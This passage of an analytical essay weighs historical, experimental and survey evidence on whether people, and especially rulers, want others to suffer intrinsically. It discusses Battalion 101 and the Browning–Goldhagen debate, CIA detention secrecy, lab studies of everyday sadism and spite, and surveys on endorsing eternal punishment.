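Refusing did these men little harm. The lieutenant announced that he would take no part in future actions without an explicit order. His superiors recalled him to Hamburg that November and later promoted him. Another man got extra guard duty and no promotion. In the worst case Browning reports, a vengeful officer assigned a man to a firing squad because the man had not yet shot anyone. Refusing at Józefów did not mean death or a concentration camp, though it was a common belief among German soldiers and police at the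 time that refusing such an order did. Kitterman (1988) examines this belief in *Those Who Said "No!"*.

The men's reluctance had practical effects. They drank vodka during the shooting and got extra rations of alcohol afterwards. In later operations the battalion usually left the most brutal work to auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps, while the Germans stood guard. Those who had shot all day at Józefów found the later killings much easier, just as a former S-21 interrogator said that torture became easier after the first time. In all, the battalion helped to kill at least 83,000 Jews.

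### Reluctant or willing

Historians disagree about what the majority felt. *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996) contains the speeches from a symposium where the two main opponents, Browning and the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen, confronted each other. Both accept that very many ordinary Germans took part, largely of their own accord. Browning attributes this to a mixture of conformity, careerism, obedience and ideology. Goldhagen argues that they killed because they believed that the Jews were evil and that killing them was right.

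Goldhagen says that no German was ever killed, jailed or seriously punished for refusing to kill Jews. His best evidence is what people did without orders. One member of Battalion 101 recalled that so many men volunteered for the firing squads that some had to stay behind. On a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war, one of Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. Over three weeks, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women and none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish prisoners. Goldhagen also notes that the medical staff who murdered disabled Germans did not torture them, and infers that the cruelty depended on what the killers thought of their victims.

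Browning had estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of the men in Battalion 101 refused or evaded the shooting, and Goldhagen said this figure had no basis in evidence. Browning answers with a witness who had no reason to excuse the killers. Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, spent eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in the Belorussian town of Mir. Three of its thirteen policemen (23 per cent) never joined the expeditions against Jews, and nobody seemed to bother them about it. The second-in-command was an enthusiastic and sadistic killer, but Rufeisen thought the policemen generally regarded the murder of Jews as something dirty that was better not discussed.

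Browning also doubts that the killers needed a special hatred of Jews. In January 1943 some of the battalion's men, on their way to the cinema, heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów, killed the twelve to fifteen elderly Poles who had not fled, burned the village down and returned to the cinema. Fourteen Luxembourgers also served in the battalion, and one German witness said they were present at every action. After the war the Luxembourgers said nothing about Jews, and nobody testified that they had refused to take part. Browning takes this as a sign that they behaved like the Germans. This part of his case is weak, because it rests on one witness and on what other people did not say.

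The Helmbrechts guards were disobeying orders, so obedience cannot explain what they did. Their choice of victims strongly suggests hatred, which supports Goldhagen's account. But he left out any uncorroborated testimony in which a perpetrator excused himself. That is a sensible precaution against lies, though it also excludes most possible evidence of reluctance. Browning's picture of a few eager killers, a few who abstained and a large middle group that went along is probably closer to the truth for Battalion 101.

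If so, conscience had a real but weak effect. Even with a fifth of 500 men refusing, 400 would be left, which was more than enough to carry out the shootings. One policeman said he had not taken up Trapp's offer because the Jews would not have escaped even if he had. Organised refusal might have achieved more, but according to Browning, the authorities court-martialled men who encouraged others not to shoot.

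The dispute affects the first two premises in opposite ways. If Goldhagen is right, a great many people wanted their victims to die and readily brutalised them. That supports the first premise in its retributive form, but it also means that conscience held back hardly anyone. If Browning is right, staff put up some resistance that rulers had to overcome, so conscience was a real limit, but fewer people wanted the suffering. His view is also less reassuring about future victims, because it implies that a state can find people to kill almost anyone.

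Interrogation takes more skill than shooting, and the shortage of staff for it was more serious. The CIA never had enough people to question its detainees, although it held only 119. In 2005 the head of one site complained that headquarters was sending problem officers, beginners or "whomever seems to be willing and able to deploy". The Senate Intelligence Committee found that many officers had serious documented problems, including histories of violence and of abusing others. A shortage of willing staff does not necessarily protect prisoners, because it can lead managers to accept the people most likely to be cruel.

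### Secrecy and exposure

The CIA held Abu Zubaydah in a foreign country partly because it would have had to declare him to the Red Cross if it had held him at an American military base. The agency withheld details of its detention programme from most of the Senate committee that was supposed to oversee it. According to an internal email from 2003, the White House was extremely concerned that Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack" if he learned what was going on. By the time President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme on 6 September 2006, 117 of the 119 detainees had entered CIA custody.

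Exposure therefore came too late for nearly all of them, but the fear of it had some effect. The FBI and the Defense Department limited their involvement because the prisons and methods did not meet traditional American standards, which left the CIA with fewer experienced interrogators. Publicity also allowed opponents to challenge the methods through legislation, and in February 2008 Congress passed a bill restricting the agency to the interrogation methods in the army's manual. Bush vetoed it, but Barack Obama imposed the same restriction by executive order within days of taking office in January 2009.

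Fear of exposure can also make things worse for a prisoner. A government that has tortured someone has a reason never to release him, or to kill him if it kills freely. CIA officers decided that Abu Zubaydah "should remain incommunicado for the remainder of his life". An interrogator told another detainee that he would never go to court, because the world could never be allowed to know what the interrogator had done to him. The existence of S-21 was kept secret, and almost nobody who entered it came out alive.

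### How the regimes ended

Publicity poses little threat to a ruler who answers to neither courts nor voters. Foreign armies ended the Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes. The Allies overran Germany in 1945, and Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978 and took Phnom Penh two weeks later.

The invaders did not go to war to stop torture in either case. Hitler had attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, and the Khmer Rouge had been raiding villages in Vietnam. Both regimes fell because they provoked stronger enemies, a mistake that a more careful tyrant could have avoided.

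Stalin and Mao died in power, in 1953 and 1976. Each ruled an enormous country that no enemy conquered, and each eventually had nuclear weapons. Other governments worked with them when it suited their interests, as the United States and Britain did with Stalin against Hitler. No popular uprising came close to removing either man.

Foreign powers had not stopped the terror under Stalin or Mao, but it eased after each man died. In the weeks before Stalin's death, his police were still forcing confessions out of a group of doctors accused of plotting to murder Soviet leaders. A month after he died, his successors freed the doctors and admitted that interrogators had used forbidden methods on them. Mao's successors arrested his most radical allies, including his widow, within a month of his death. New leaders may have good reasons to end a terror, since senior officials in both countries had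 been among its victims.

This is the clearest case of a limit that stopped a ruler, because Stalin had shown no sign of stopping himself. But a ruler's death gives his victims only a chance of relief. In North Korea, power has twice passed from father to son, and the political prison camps are still there. Policy changes in a democracy can also be easy to reverse. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned in 2014 that a later president could undo Obama's order "with the stroke of a pen".

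### The means they did not use

The best evidence against the second premise is that these rulers could have kept people alive and in pain for years, and mostly didn't. Doing so takes no advanced technology, only a cell, food, guards and perhaps a doctor, and every one of these states had them. Yet S-21 killed its prisoners when their confessions were finished, and Battalion 101 killed 1,500 people in a day. The CIA did plan to hold a man for life, but to keep him quiet. Even the public executions of early modern Europe, which the authorities often meant to be agonising, were usually over within hours. If many powerful people had wanted their victims to suffer for as long as possible, we would expect to find at least a few prisons run for that purpose.

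Prolonged torture took far more labour and food than killing. At Józefów, about 500 men killed 1,500 people in one day. Holding those victims for a year in a prison with one guard for every ten inmates would have taken about 55,000 working days, more than a hundred times as many. If Duch had kept everyone who entered S-21 alive, he would have had more than 12,000 prisoners to feed by January 1979, in a country where people were starving. Most of these regimes were also fighting a war or expecting one, and living prisoners can escape, testify or become a cause for the opposition. A ruler might therefore have killed people he would have preferred to keep in torment, so we can learn little from his choice about what he would do if tormenting them took almost no resources and carried almost no risk.

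This reply is convincing for thousands of victims, but much less so for a handful of personal enemies. Hitler hated the men who had tried to kill him in July 1944, and he could easily have kept ten of them in cells for as long as his regime lasted. Instead he ordered their deaths, though slow ones according to Glad's article. Stalin had his old rivals shot after their show trials, although his state held millions of prisoners and could easily have held a few more. Perhaps each man feared a rescue or thought that only a dead enemy was safe. The simpler explanation is that killing these enemies gave them all the revenge and security they wanted.

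The second premise therefore looks doubtful for the best-known dictators and unproven for everyone else. Rulers are few, and perhaps none in the last century had a strong and lasting wish for others to suffer. People lower down who might have had such a wish, like the sadistic policeman at Mir, did not decide how long their victims lived.

Better evidence would come from situations in which torture took few resources and posed little danger to the torturer. Historians could look at how rulers treated individual enemies who were already securely held and had nothing left to confess. If a ruler repeatedly delayed their deaths, or had doctors revive them for no practical reason, that would suggest he wanted more suffering than he could usually inflict. Private letters or diaries would also help if they showed someone regretting a victim's death for reasons other than lost information or an awkward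 inquiry. The most useful cases would be those in which torture came to require fewer resources while the same people remained in charge. If they then kept their victims in pain for longer, a lack of resources had been holding them back; if nothing changed, they had probably already been doing what they wanted.

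## Laboratory experiments on enjoying and wanting others' pain

Researchers can design experiments without the orders, threats and demands for confessions that make motives hard to identify in the records of S-21 and the SS. If some participants still choose to cause pain, and enjoy it more when the victim feels it, an intrinsic motive becomes a much better explanation. However, researchers have to fake the harm or keep it trivial.

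### Insects and noise

The best-known experiments concern "everyday sadism", a milder form of sadism that psychologists find in people who are neither criminals nor patients. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) asked 71 psychology students to choose one of four unpleasant jobs. Nineteen chose to kill live pill bugs in what looked like a grinder, 19 to help the experimenter kill them, 24 to clean dirty toilets and nine to endure ice water. The bugs had names, such as Muffin, and a hidden barrier protected them.

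The students also rated themselves on statements such as "Hurting people is exciting". After adjusting for the other dark traits, gender and fear of bugs, a student whose sadism score was one standard deviation higher had about twice the odds of choosing to kill bugs. Without the adjustments for gender and fear, the effect was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Among high scorers, those who killed bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose another job, while low scorers reported similar pleasure whichever job they chose. But the students picked their own jobs, so those who killed bugs may have been in a better mood to begin with.

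The researchers left out any pleasant job because nearly everyone would have taken it. The experiment therefore measured which of four nasty jobs people preferred, and gives little evidence about whether anyone would go looking for something to kill.

In the second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent. The winner of each round could blast the loser with noise of up to 90 decibels, roughly as loud as a lawnmower, for up to five seconds. The opponent always chose no noise, so the students had nothing to avenge. For 32 of them, sending a blast took no effort. In this group, the strength of the blasts correlated at 0.57 with sadism and 0.62 with psychopathy, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Students with high sadism scores also tended to turn the noise up once they could see that the opponent would not fight back.

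The other 39 had to count letters in paragraphs of nonsense text before each blast. This condition matters most here because someone who does tedious work just to hurt a harmless stranger seems to want the hurt itself. Sadism correlated at 0.40 with how many times students did the work. When the researchers adjusted for the other dark traits and gender, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and it was weaker still without the adjustment for gender (p = 0.14). Judging by the reported statistics, this analysis included only about 27 people. Buckels and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary that "only sadists were willing to work" for the opportunity. Their data are consistent with that claim but far too weak to establish it.

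### Whether the victim has to suffer

Chester, DeWall and Enjaian later ran eight much larger studies, with 2,255 participants in all, published as *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (2019). Some participants chose how much harsh noise to play to another person, and others chose how much hot sauce someone who hated spicy food would have to eat. People with higher sadism scores did more harm, both to those who had provoked them and to those who had done nothing. The link held after the researchers controlled for impulsivity, general aggressiveness and other dark traits.

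One of the eight studies tested whether sadists' enjoyment of aggression depends on believing that the victim suffered. As Chester explains in an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers told half the participants that their noise had given the other person a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been only slightly annoying. High scorers enjoyed the aggression more than low scorers did only if they believed the victim had suffered. If they thought the noise had done no harm, they enjoyed it less than low scorers did.

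This study is the best laboratory evidence that some people's pleasure depends on another person's pain. If the participants had simply liked making noise, winning or breaking a rule, the news about the migraine should not have mattered. Believing that the victim suffers seems to be enough, so simulated victims that feel nothing might satisfy a sadist who believes they are suffering. The study shows what the participants enjoyed, but their motive for choosing the noise remains an inference, because a person can enjoy a result without having aimed at it.

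The pleasure did not last, and soon after the aggression people with high sadism scores reported more sadness and anger. According to the University of Kentucky's *Do sadists feel sad after inflicting pain*, the researchers had expected the opposite. Chester compares the effect to a hangover and suggests that a sadist might seek another victim to get rid of it. If he is right, the wish to hurt someone could keep returning indefinitely, but a person might equally learn that cruelty makes them feel worse and give it up. The studies measured mood only once, shortly afterwards, so they don't show which happens.

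Other evidence on mood points the other way. The review *Sadism and Personality Disorders* describes an experiment in which researchers told participants to start by killing either one bug or five. Those who started with five had a more favourable change in mood. The review suggests that repeated cruelty may dull a person's reaction to it and eventually make it enjoyable. But getting used to killing insects is very different from wanting people to suffer, and the more favourable change in mood could reflect relief rather than enjoyment.

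Enjoying harm and being willing to inflict it are also partly separate. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, participants read descriptions of people coming to harm. Their scores for everyday sadism correlated at only 0.22 with good feelings about general harm, but at 0.44 with willingness to inflict something similar. For emotional harm, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.37. Some of the people who said they would do such things evidently expected little pleasure from it, which suggests callousness, anger or a wish for control.

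*Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad* (Regehr, Williams and Buckels, 2025) reports four studies in which a total of 952 participants made repeated choices on a computer. In the main version, choosing a smiling icon led to a pleasant picture and choosing a frowning one led to an unpleasant picture, such as a suffering animal, an injury or rubbish. The researchers then offered points for choosing the frowning icon, though the points couldn't be exchanged for anything. People with higher sadism scores were willing to choose it for fewer points, but so were people with higher scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

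Two of the studies tested whether people who like pictures of suffering look at them for longer, and they did not. They spent less time on the pleasant pictures, and Regehr and colleagues conclude that a dislike of those pictures was probably the main reason for their choices. A person who finds other people's happiness irritating may well harm them, but would not necessarily want them in pain. The unpleasant pictures included guns and rubbish as well as victims, so the studies are a weak test of whether people enjoy suffering. They are still a useful warning against assuming that every odd choice shows such enjoyment.

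### Punishment that nobody will notice

In all these experiments, some or all of the victims had done nothing wrong. Retribution requires a wrongdoer, and retributive motives are usually hard to isolate because punishment also deters. In a 2014 study, Molly Crockett, Yagiz Özdemir and Ernst Fehr let people pay to punish a cheat who would never learn of the punishment, so it could not teach the cheat anything or deter anyone. Both the cheat's victims and uninvolved observers often paid anyway.

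This separates desert from deterrence about as cleanly as a laboratory can. But the punishment was a loss of money, so hiding it from the cheat removed much of the pain along with the deterrence. The participants demonstrably wanted the cheat to end up with less, but this doesn't show that they wanted the cheat to feel worse. The people who said they punished for retribution were not the ones who paid more for hidden punishment, so what people say about this motive may be a poor guide to what they do.

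Experiments on revenge give a better idea of when the wish to see someone suffer ends. In studies from 2009 onwards, the psychologist Mario Gollwitzer and his colleagues found that seeing an offender suffer was not enough to satisfy people. They were more satisfied when the offender understood that the suffering was a response to the offence and, in a 2014 study, when the offender also showed signs of changing for the better. For people like these, punishment has a natural end point. There might be none for someone who believes in eternal punishment, or for someone whose supposed offenders can never show the right kind of remorse, as the prisoners at S-21 could not.

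Retaliation can also be pleasant. In *Do People Hurt Others Because It Feels Good?*, published by the International Society for Research on Aggression, Chester describes scanning people's brains while they retaliated against someone who had repeatedly provoked them. Their aggression was associated with activity in the brain's reward circuitry, and people who restrained this reward response more were less aggressive. Reward activity alone doesn't show what people find rewarding. It could be the other person's pain, the restored balance or simply the chance to hit back. *Non-Sadistic Pleasure from Pain?* also raises the possibility that people who report pleasure at a wrongdoer's pain are partly displaying their own moral identity.

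### Paying to leave others worse off

Economists measure spite with games in which players can destroy each other's money. Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001) let players spend some of their own winnings to "burn" someone else's, and a majority did. Richer players lost more, so many burners probably acted out of envy or a sense of fairness. In Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh's "joy-of-destruction" game (2009), players who did not have to fear retaliation destroyed money in almost 40 per cent of their decisions.

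These shares are much larger than most people would guess, but they are evidence of spite at most, not sadism, because the loser ends up only a little poorer and perhaps annoyed. Some players may also destroy money because the game gives them nothing else interesting to do, which is a problem in the noise and insect experiments too. The games do show that fear of retaliation is not the only thing that keeps people from harming strangers, since many players in Abbink and Sadrieh's game had no retaliation to fear and still left the other player's money alone.

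### The dispute over sadism and psychopathy

Most of the claims about sadists depend on questionnaires that distinguish them from psychopaths. The distinction matters because callousness alone is not an intrinsic motive to hurt others. If the sadism questionnaires actually measure psychopathy, the finding that their scores predict cruelty "after allowing for psychopathy" means little.

Blötner and Mokros (2023), in *The next distinction without a difference*, found that short scales for psychopathy and sadism are largely redundant. Blötner, Spormann and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in a conceptual replication, *Measures of Subclinical Psychopathy and Everyday Sadism are Still Redundant*. A July 2026 review by Quinapanta-Castro, Suárez López and colleagues, *Psychopathy and Sadism*, reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 between the two traits in people outside prisons and clinics, after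 correction for measurement error. With that correction, the questionnaires rank people in almost the same order.

The same review found a pooled correlation of only 0.24 between psychopathy and sadism across studies that used many different measures, often in prisons and clinics. Method probably explains much of the difference. In a questionnaire, the same person answers both sets of questions, which often have similar wording. In a prison study, a clinician may rate psychopathy from an interview while someone else may rate sadism from the crime. The review also found that the correlation varied widely between studies, so the pooled figure is only a rough summary.

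The narrative review *Sadism* sets out the two main arguments for treating sadism as a separate trait. Sadism's correlations with the other dark traits are mostly moderate when uncorrected for measurement error, and it helps to predict trolling, cyberbullying and blasting others with noise beyond what those traits predict. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because when two scores measure nearly the same thing, a small difference in how well each questionnaire works can make one score seem to have an effect of its own.

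The Short Dark Tetrad, a widely used questionnaire, measures sadism separately from psychopathy. *Screening for Dark Personalities* explains that the researchers removed items about physically hurting people because they overlapped too much with psychopathy, and kept items about watching violence, such as enjoying violent films or fights. The removed items were the closest to the intrinsic motive that matters here, so a boxing fan may score higher on the sadism scale than someone who quietly wants an acquaintance to suffer.

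*Sadism* criticises another item, "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people", because it is about temper. *Understanding Sadism*, a forum post, objects to an item about humiliating others "to keep them in line", because people may do that for discipline without enjoying it. Some researchers also count a desire for power as part of sadism, which would make the Auschwitz roll-call officer P. a sadist even if he felt nothing at his prisoners' pain.

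This dispute affects the migraine experiment less than the rest. Even if its questionnaire actually measured psychopathy, people with high scores still enjoyed the aggression more when they believed it had caused pain. One could then say that some psychopaths enjoy others' pain rather than being merely indifferent to it, and the first premise of the argument would not be weakened.

### How far small harms can be a guide

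Many of the participants in these experiments were psychology students of about 20. In *Those who (enjoy to) hurt* (2024), 120 people in Maastricht did an insect task and a noise task, some of them from the general public and aged up to 55 (described in PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind*). This sample was broader, but it still consisted of people who volunteer for research. No one has run such an experiment on dictators, or on anyone else who could hurt thousands of people without being held accountable.

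The tasks also depend on deception. A student who suspects that the opponent doesn't exist can press the button without believing that it hurts anyone. Even students who believe the opponent is real know that a university would hardly let them injure someone. In the noise game, a player may also have an instrumental motive, hoping that a loud blast will unsettle the opponent and help to win the next round. *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases* used a version of the game and cautions that it doesn't directly separate provoked from unprovoked aggression.

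The larger problem is extrapolating from mild harm to extreme harm. People often enjoy small misfortunes because they are small. Someone who laughs when a friend gets a mouthful of hot sauce would normally stop if the friend collapsed, because the friend's distress would outweigh the fun. A correlation between sadism scores and a few seconds of noise covers only harms that cause most people little distress. It gives no reason to think that the same people would want someone to suffer an hour of agony, let alone agony that never ended. Their pleasure in the moment is an especially poor basis for predicting a lifelong project, since it had already given way to bad feelings by the time Chester's team asked again.

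But the experiments cannot rule such people out either. If one person in a thousand wanted others to suffer without limit, a sample of 71 students would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including one. Chester's 2,255 participants would probably have included one or two, but they would not have stood out. Participants in these studies could do no more than choose the loudest noise or the most hot sauce, and plenty of ordinary people may have done the same.

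## Surveys of how many people say they want others to suffer

Surveys reach far more people than laboratory experiments and can cover any harm, but respondents only have to tick a box.

### Wishing suffering on some people

The largest set of answers comes from research on the "Dark Factor", a trait that some psychologists consider the common core of sadism, psychopathy and the other dark traits. They describe it as a tendency to pursue one's own interests ruthlessly, even when this harms others, and sometimes for the sake of harming them. *How and why aversive personality is expressed in political preferences* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2024) reports three studies of how the trait relates to political views, with over 66,000 participants from 38 countries. A public dataset from this research contains more than 37,000 people's answers to a 16-item questionnaire with a five-point scale.

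Of those who answered, nearly 17% agreed or strongly agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them (10.3% agreed and 6.4% strongly agreed). About 21% agreed or strongly agreed that they would take a punch so that someone they disliked got two (13.4% agreed and 7.7% strongly agreed). These percentages are not weighted to make the samples resemble each country's population.

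As worded, both items describe an intrinsic motive, since the respondent gains nothing from the other person's pain and even accepts harm to bring it about. But neither item gives a reason for the wish. The "some people" in the first item could be strangers or one man who abused the respondent's child. That item also doesn't specify how much they should suffer or for how long, and going to hell is no real sacrifice for someone who doesn't believe in it. The punch item is closer to spite, because the aim is for the other person to come off worse, and respondents may also agree with it out of bravado.

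Revenge probably accounts for many of these answers. In the 2021 wave of the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running German survey, about 12% agreed that they take revenge when they suffer a serious wrong. In the Dark Factor data, just under 12% of respondents disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, while 17% wanted to make some people suffer. So at least about 5% had this wish without denying that hurting people would bother them. They sound more like people who are furious with somebody than like sadists, although anyone who agrees with every statement would also be in this group.

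Some of the answers are certainly insincere. By a common rule of thumb, about 4% of respondents will give absurd answers to almost any survey, and subtracting them still leaves about 13%. Random clicking is a larger worry. Two of the five options count as agreement, so if one respondent in ten clicked at random, they alone would add four percentage points. On the other hand, people have more reason to hide a wish to hurt someone than to invent one.

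Far fewer people give consistently dark answers than agree with a single dark statement. More than two million people have taken a version of the test on the researchers' website, and only about 3% score as high as someone who agrees with every dark statement and disagrees with every kind one. The test-takers chose to take a test of their dark side, so they are not a representative sample of the public either.

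### Eternal pain for the deserving

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by David Althaus and his co-authors, reports a survey about a far more extreme wish. In it, 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia rated three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that "if hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it" in order "to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Another was that the respondent would, if they could, create "a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever", and the other was that the world should have such a system.

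The researchers then discarded nearly two thirds of the respondents and analysed the remaining 1,084. To stay in, people had to pass two attention checks, say that they had answered with complete honesty, and give a plausible age or year of birth. Their answers also had to be roughly consistent. They were asked what proportion of all people deserve extremely happy lives and, on a later page, what proportion deserve unbearable pain forever. The researchers removed anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%.

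Many of the remaining respondents still contradicted themselves, so the researchers also set a three-part test. Respondents had to agree with one of the statements, rating it at least 5 out of 7. When asked how long the most evil people should feel extreme, unbearable pain, they had to choose "Forever" from eleven options that began with "Not at all". They also had to say that at least 1% of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever.

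For the statement about creating hell, 11–14% of respondents passed the whole test in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Many more people agreed with the statements than passed the test, especially outside the US and the UK.

| Statement | Agreed: US and UK | Agreed: other four countries | Passed the test: US, UK and Pakistan | Passed the test: China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
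|---|---|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create a system of eternal pain | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| The world should have such a system | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |

The extra questions made a large difference in Pakistan, where 51% agreed that people should create hell, but only 25% both agreed and chose "Forever", and 10.5% passed all three parts. About half of those who endorsed suffering "forever" in the statement chose a shorter time when asked about duration. Pakistan's sample was also the least reliable, with only 13% of respondents meeting the inclusion criteria.

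The differences between countries are less certain than they may look in the table. With an average of about 180 respondents per country, a result of 12% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The US and UK figures for agreement come from people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and the figures for the other four countries come from people recruited through another site, Positly. Differences between the two sites' users could explain part of the gap between the US and UK and the other countries.

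The wish to create hell correlated at only 0.25 with sadism. Sadistic people were somewhat more likely to want hell, but sadism accounts for only a small part of the difference between those who wanted it and those who did not. The researchers chose a sadism questionnaire with no items about people deserving to suffer, so the two measures don't overlap in wording. Correlations with several items on ideological fanaticism were similar or slightly higher, from 0.26 to 0.37. One of these items was the claim that some sources of knowledge are always correct and that nobody should ever doubt them. These results fit a retributive motive better than a taste for cruelty, as one would expect from questions about "evil" and "deserving" people.

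### What careless answers could explain

Random clicking cannot produce results this high. Someone who clicks at random has a three in seven chance of choosing one of the agreeing answers on the seven-point scale, and a one in eleven chance of choosing "Forever". Nearly every position on the slider is 1% or more, so almost all random clickers would meet the last condition. If everyone in a country clicked at random, we would therefore expect about 3/7 × 1/11, or 4%, to pass, not 11%. Adding random clickers to a sample in which more than 4% sincerely hold the view would lower the result.

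Other bad answering habits could raise the result. Some people agree with nearly any statement in a questionnaire. If they choose the duration at random, they pass one time in eleven, or 9%. But "Forever" was the last option in the list, so those who also tend to pick the last option will pass nearly every time. If one respondent in twenty did this, they would add about five percentage points, almost half of the lowest result. The rule about numbers excludes people who drag both sliders to the far end, because their total is 200%, but it misses those who move the second slider only a little way.

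Respondents can also pay attention and still not mean their answers literally. Althaus and his co-authors suspect that many people in a hurry read such questions as asking whether they oppose evil people, and answer that they strongly do. Each part of the test gives them another chance to condemn evil, so the test removes people who contradict themselves but not people who exaggerate consistently. The researchers could check for this by reversing the order of the options for half the respondents, or by adding a statement that nobody deserves to suffer forever.

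Readers raised some of these doubts in an online debate about China and AI. In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) asked whether it would be worse for China's Communist Party to lead in AI than for the United States to do so. In the comments, one of the survey's authors suggested that the Chinese answers, if they held up, would count against a future that China dominated. A reader replied that, in the supplementary data, a quarter of the Chinese respondents apparently thought that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal, unbearable pain. The reader suspected a mix-up or random answers.

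The researchers replied that this figure came from the unfiltered sample. Among the Chinese respondents who met the criteria, a quarter thought that at least 10% of people deserved such pain. The reader answered that such a large drop showed how carelessly many Chinese participants had responded, and that the filtered answers from China might still be less reliable than the Western ones. Careless answers are a good reason to distrust the ranking of countries, but they do less to explain the British and American results, which came from more careful respondents and were still well above 4%.

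The same reader proposed using response times to estimate which respondents had answered carelessly. Clare Harris, who analysed the data, replied that the team had not recorded times for individual questions and that she did not accept the assumptions behind response-time models. She pointed out that random answers would rarely pass the three-part test. She also reported that the share who passed hardly changed when she included everyone, even those who had failed the attention checks.

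This last result is less reassuring than it seems. If the roughly 2,000 excluded people had clicked at random, only about 4% of them would have been counted in the share, and including them would have reduced a result of 15% to about 8%. Since the share hardly changed, the excluded people must have been counted about as often as the others. Perhaps they held the same views. But perhaps they tended to agree and to pick extreme answers, in which case some of the people who passed the checks probably answered that way too. A stricter sample of 748 people, all fluent in the survey's language and whose written comments showed real engagement, gave similar but somewhat less retributive results.

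The paper accepts most of the other objections. Professionals translated the survey, but words such as "deserving" may still have meant different things in different languages. Online samples also differ from the public. Among American respondents, 39% of those from Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% of those from Positly, a figure much closer to those in representative surveys of the country. The true share of people who hold these views could therefore be well below or above the published range, though the survey makes it hard to believe that the share is close to zero.

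### Hell and its secular counterparts

Religion is an obvious source of such answers, since hell is a central idea in Christianity and Islam, which together have more than four billion followers. By one count, the Quran has at least 92 significant passages about hell and 62 about paradise. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked", but added that their joy would come directly from God's justice and their own deliverance, and only indirectly from the punishment.

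A believer may endorse the statement about creating hell simply to affirm that hell is just. Christianity and Islam both reserve judgment to God, and Althaus and co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed that people should build a hell. Most theologians would probably call the idea blasphemy. Many believers also reject eternal torment. Some Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone, others that unsaved souls cease to exist, and Sufi Muslims emphasise mercy over retribution. In Hinduism and Buddhism, the nearest thing to hell is temporary.

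But loyalty to religious doctrine can't explain all the answers. The two statements about a "system" don't mention hell or God, and nearly as many people passed the test with them. Most people in China and the UK are not religious, yet the Chinese results were among the highest and the British ones were similar to those from the much more religious US. Secular movements have also singled out people they thought deserved no mercy, such as the Khmer Rouge's "enemies". Religion may give some people the idea of endless punishment, but people without it can evidently want it too.

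Some respondents may not have had a retributive motive. Someone might want hell to exist because the threat of it would make people behave better. The statement about creating hell mentions punishment, but it is also compatible with this instrumental motive. Such a person might be satisfied if everyone believed in hell, even if nobody was in it.

### Narrow wishes and broad ones

Most people's ideas about punishment are at least partly retributive, but they usually apply only to a small number of serious wrongdoers and stop well short of extreme or permanent suffering. If a punishment has to fit the crime, a crime that did finite harm seems to call for a finite punishment, and once the offender has served it, there is no longer a reason to keep hurting him. Some theologians have answered that an offence against an infinite God deserves an infinite punishment. Fanatics avoid this limit by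 regarding their enemies as irredeemably evil, and they may count everyone who disagrees with them as an enemy.

More than half of the survey's respondents said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. Taken literally, 1% is about 80 million people, but someone thinking of a few tyrants and serial killers may have picked it as the smallest figure above zero. Rounding can't explain the answers of the quarter of respondents who said 7% or more, which is well over half a billion people. Either they were careless with percentages or they think far more people deserve eternal agony than have ever committed a serious crime.

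### From agreeing to acting

Survey respondents can agree with a sentence about evil people in general without having to choose a victim, hear anyone beg or take responsibility for a mistake. In Crockett's experiment on hidden punishment, a stated belief in retribution did not predict who paid more to punish. At Józefów, many of the policemen found it hard to shoot people in front of them, though most did it.

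People can also have a vivid wish for someone to suffer and still be determined not to act on it. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of Hitler in such pain that every moment feels endless, but he is adamant that he would never want to carry it out. A survey that asked only what Hitler deserved might not have distinguished Sapolsky from someone who would want to.

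Althaus and his co-authors reply that this gap could shrink. With a sufficiently powerful AI, they suggest, carrying out a wish might become as quick and abstract as answering a survey, because the AI would ask what its user wanted and then do it. They compare this with the crew who dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, who probably could not have killed the city's inhabitants by hand. Distance does make killing easier, but the crew also had orders and a war to win, and they could not change their minds once the bomb had fallen. Unlike the crew, a person who created a system of eternal punishment could reconsider every day afterwards, unless they had made it impossible to stop.

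Researchers could partly find out how many people would reconsider. They could put the same questions to the same people a few months later, or describe a particular prisoner and ask at what point his pain should end. One reader of the results proposed having a chatbot interview the people who passed the test and gently argue for a view more averse to suffering. If most of them changed their answers after a few minutes' thought, the percentages would mainly reflect how people talk about evil. Those who kept their answers with a real person in mind and after hearing the objections would be much better evidence for the retributive form of the first premise.

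## Crimes and abuse that technology has already extended

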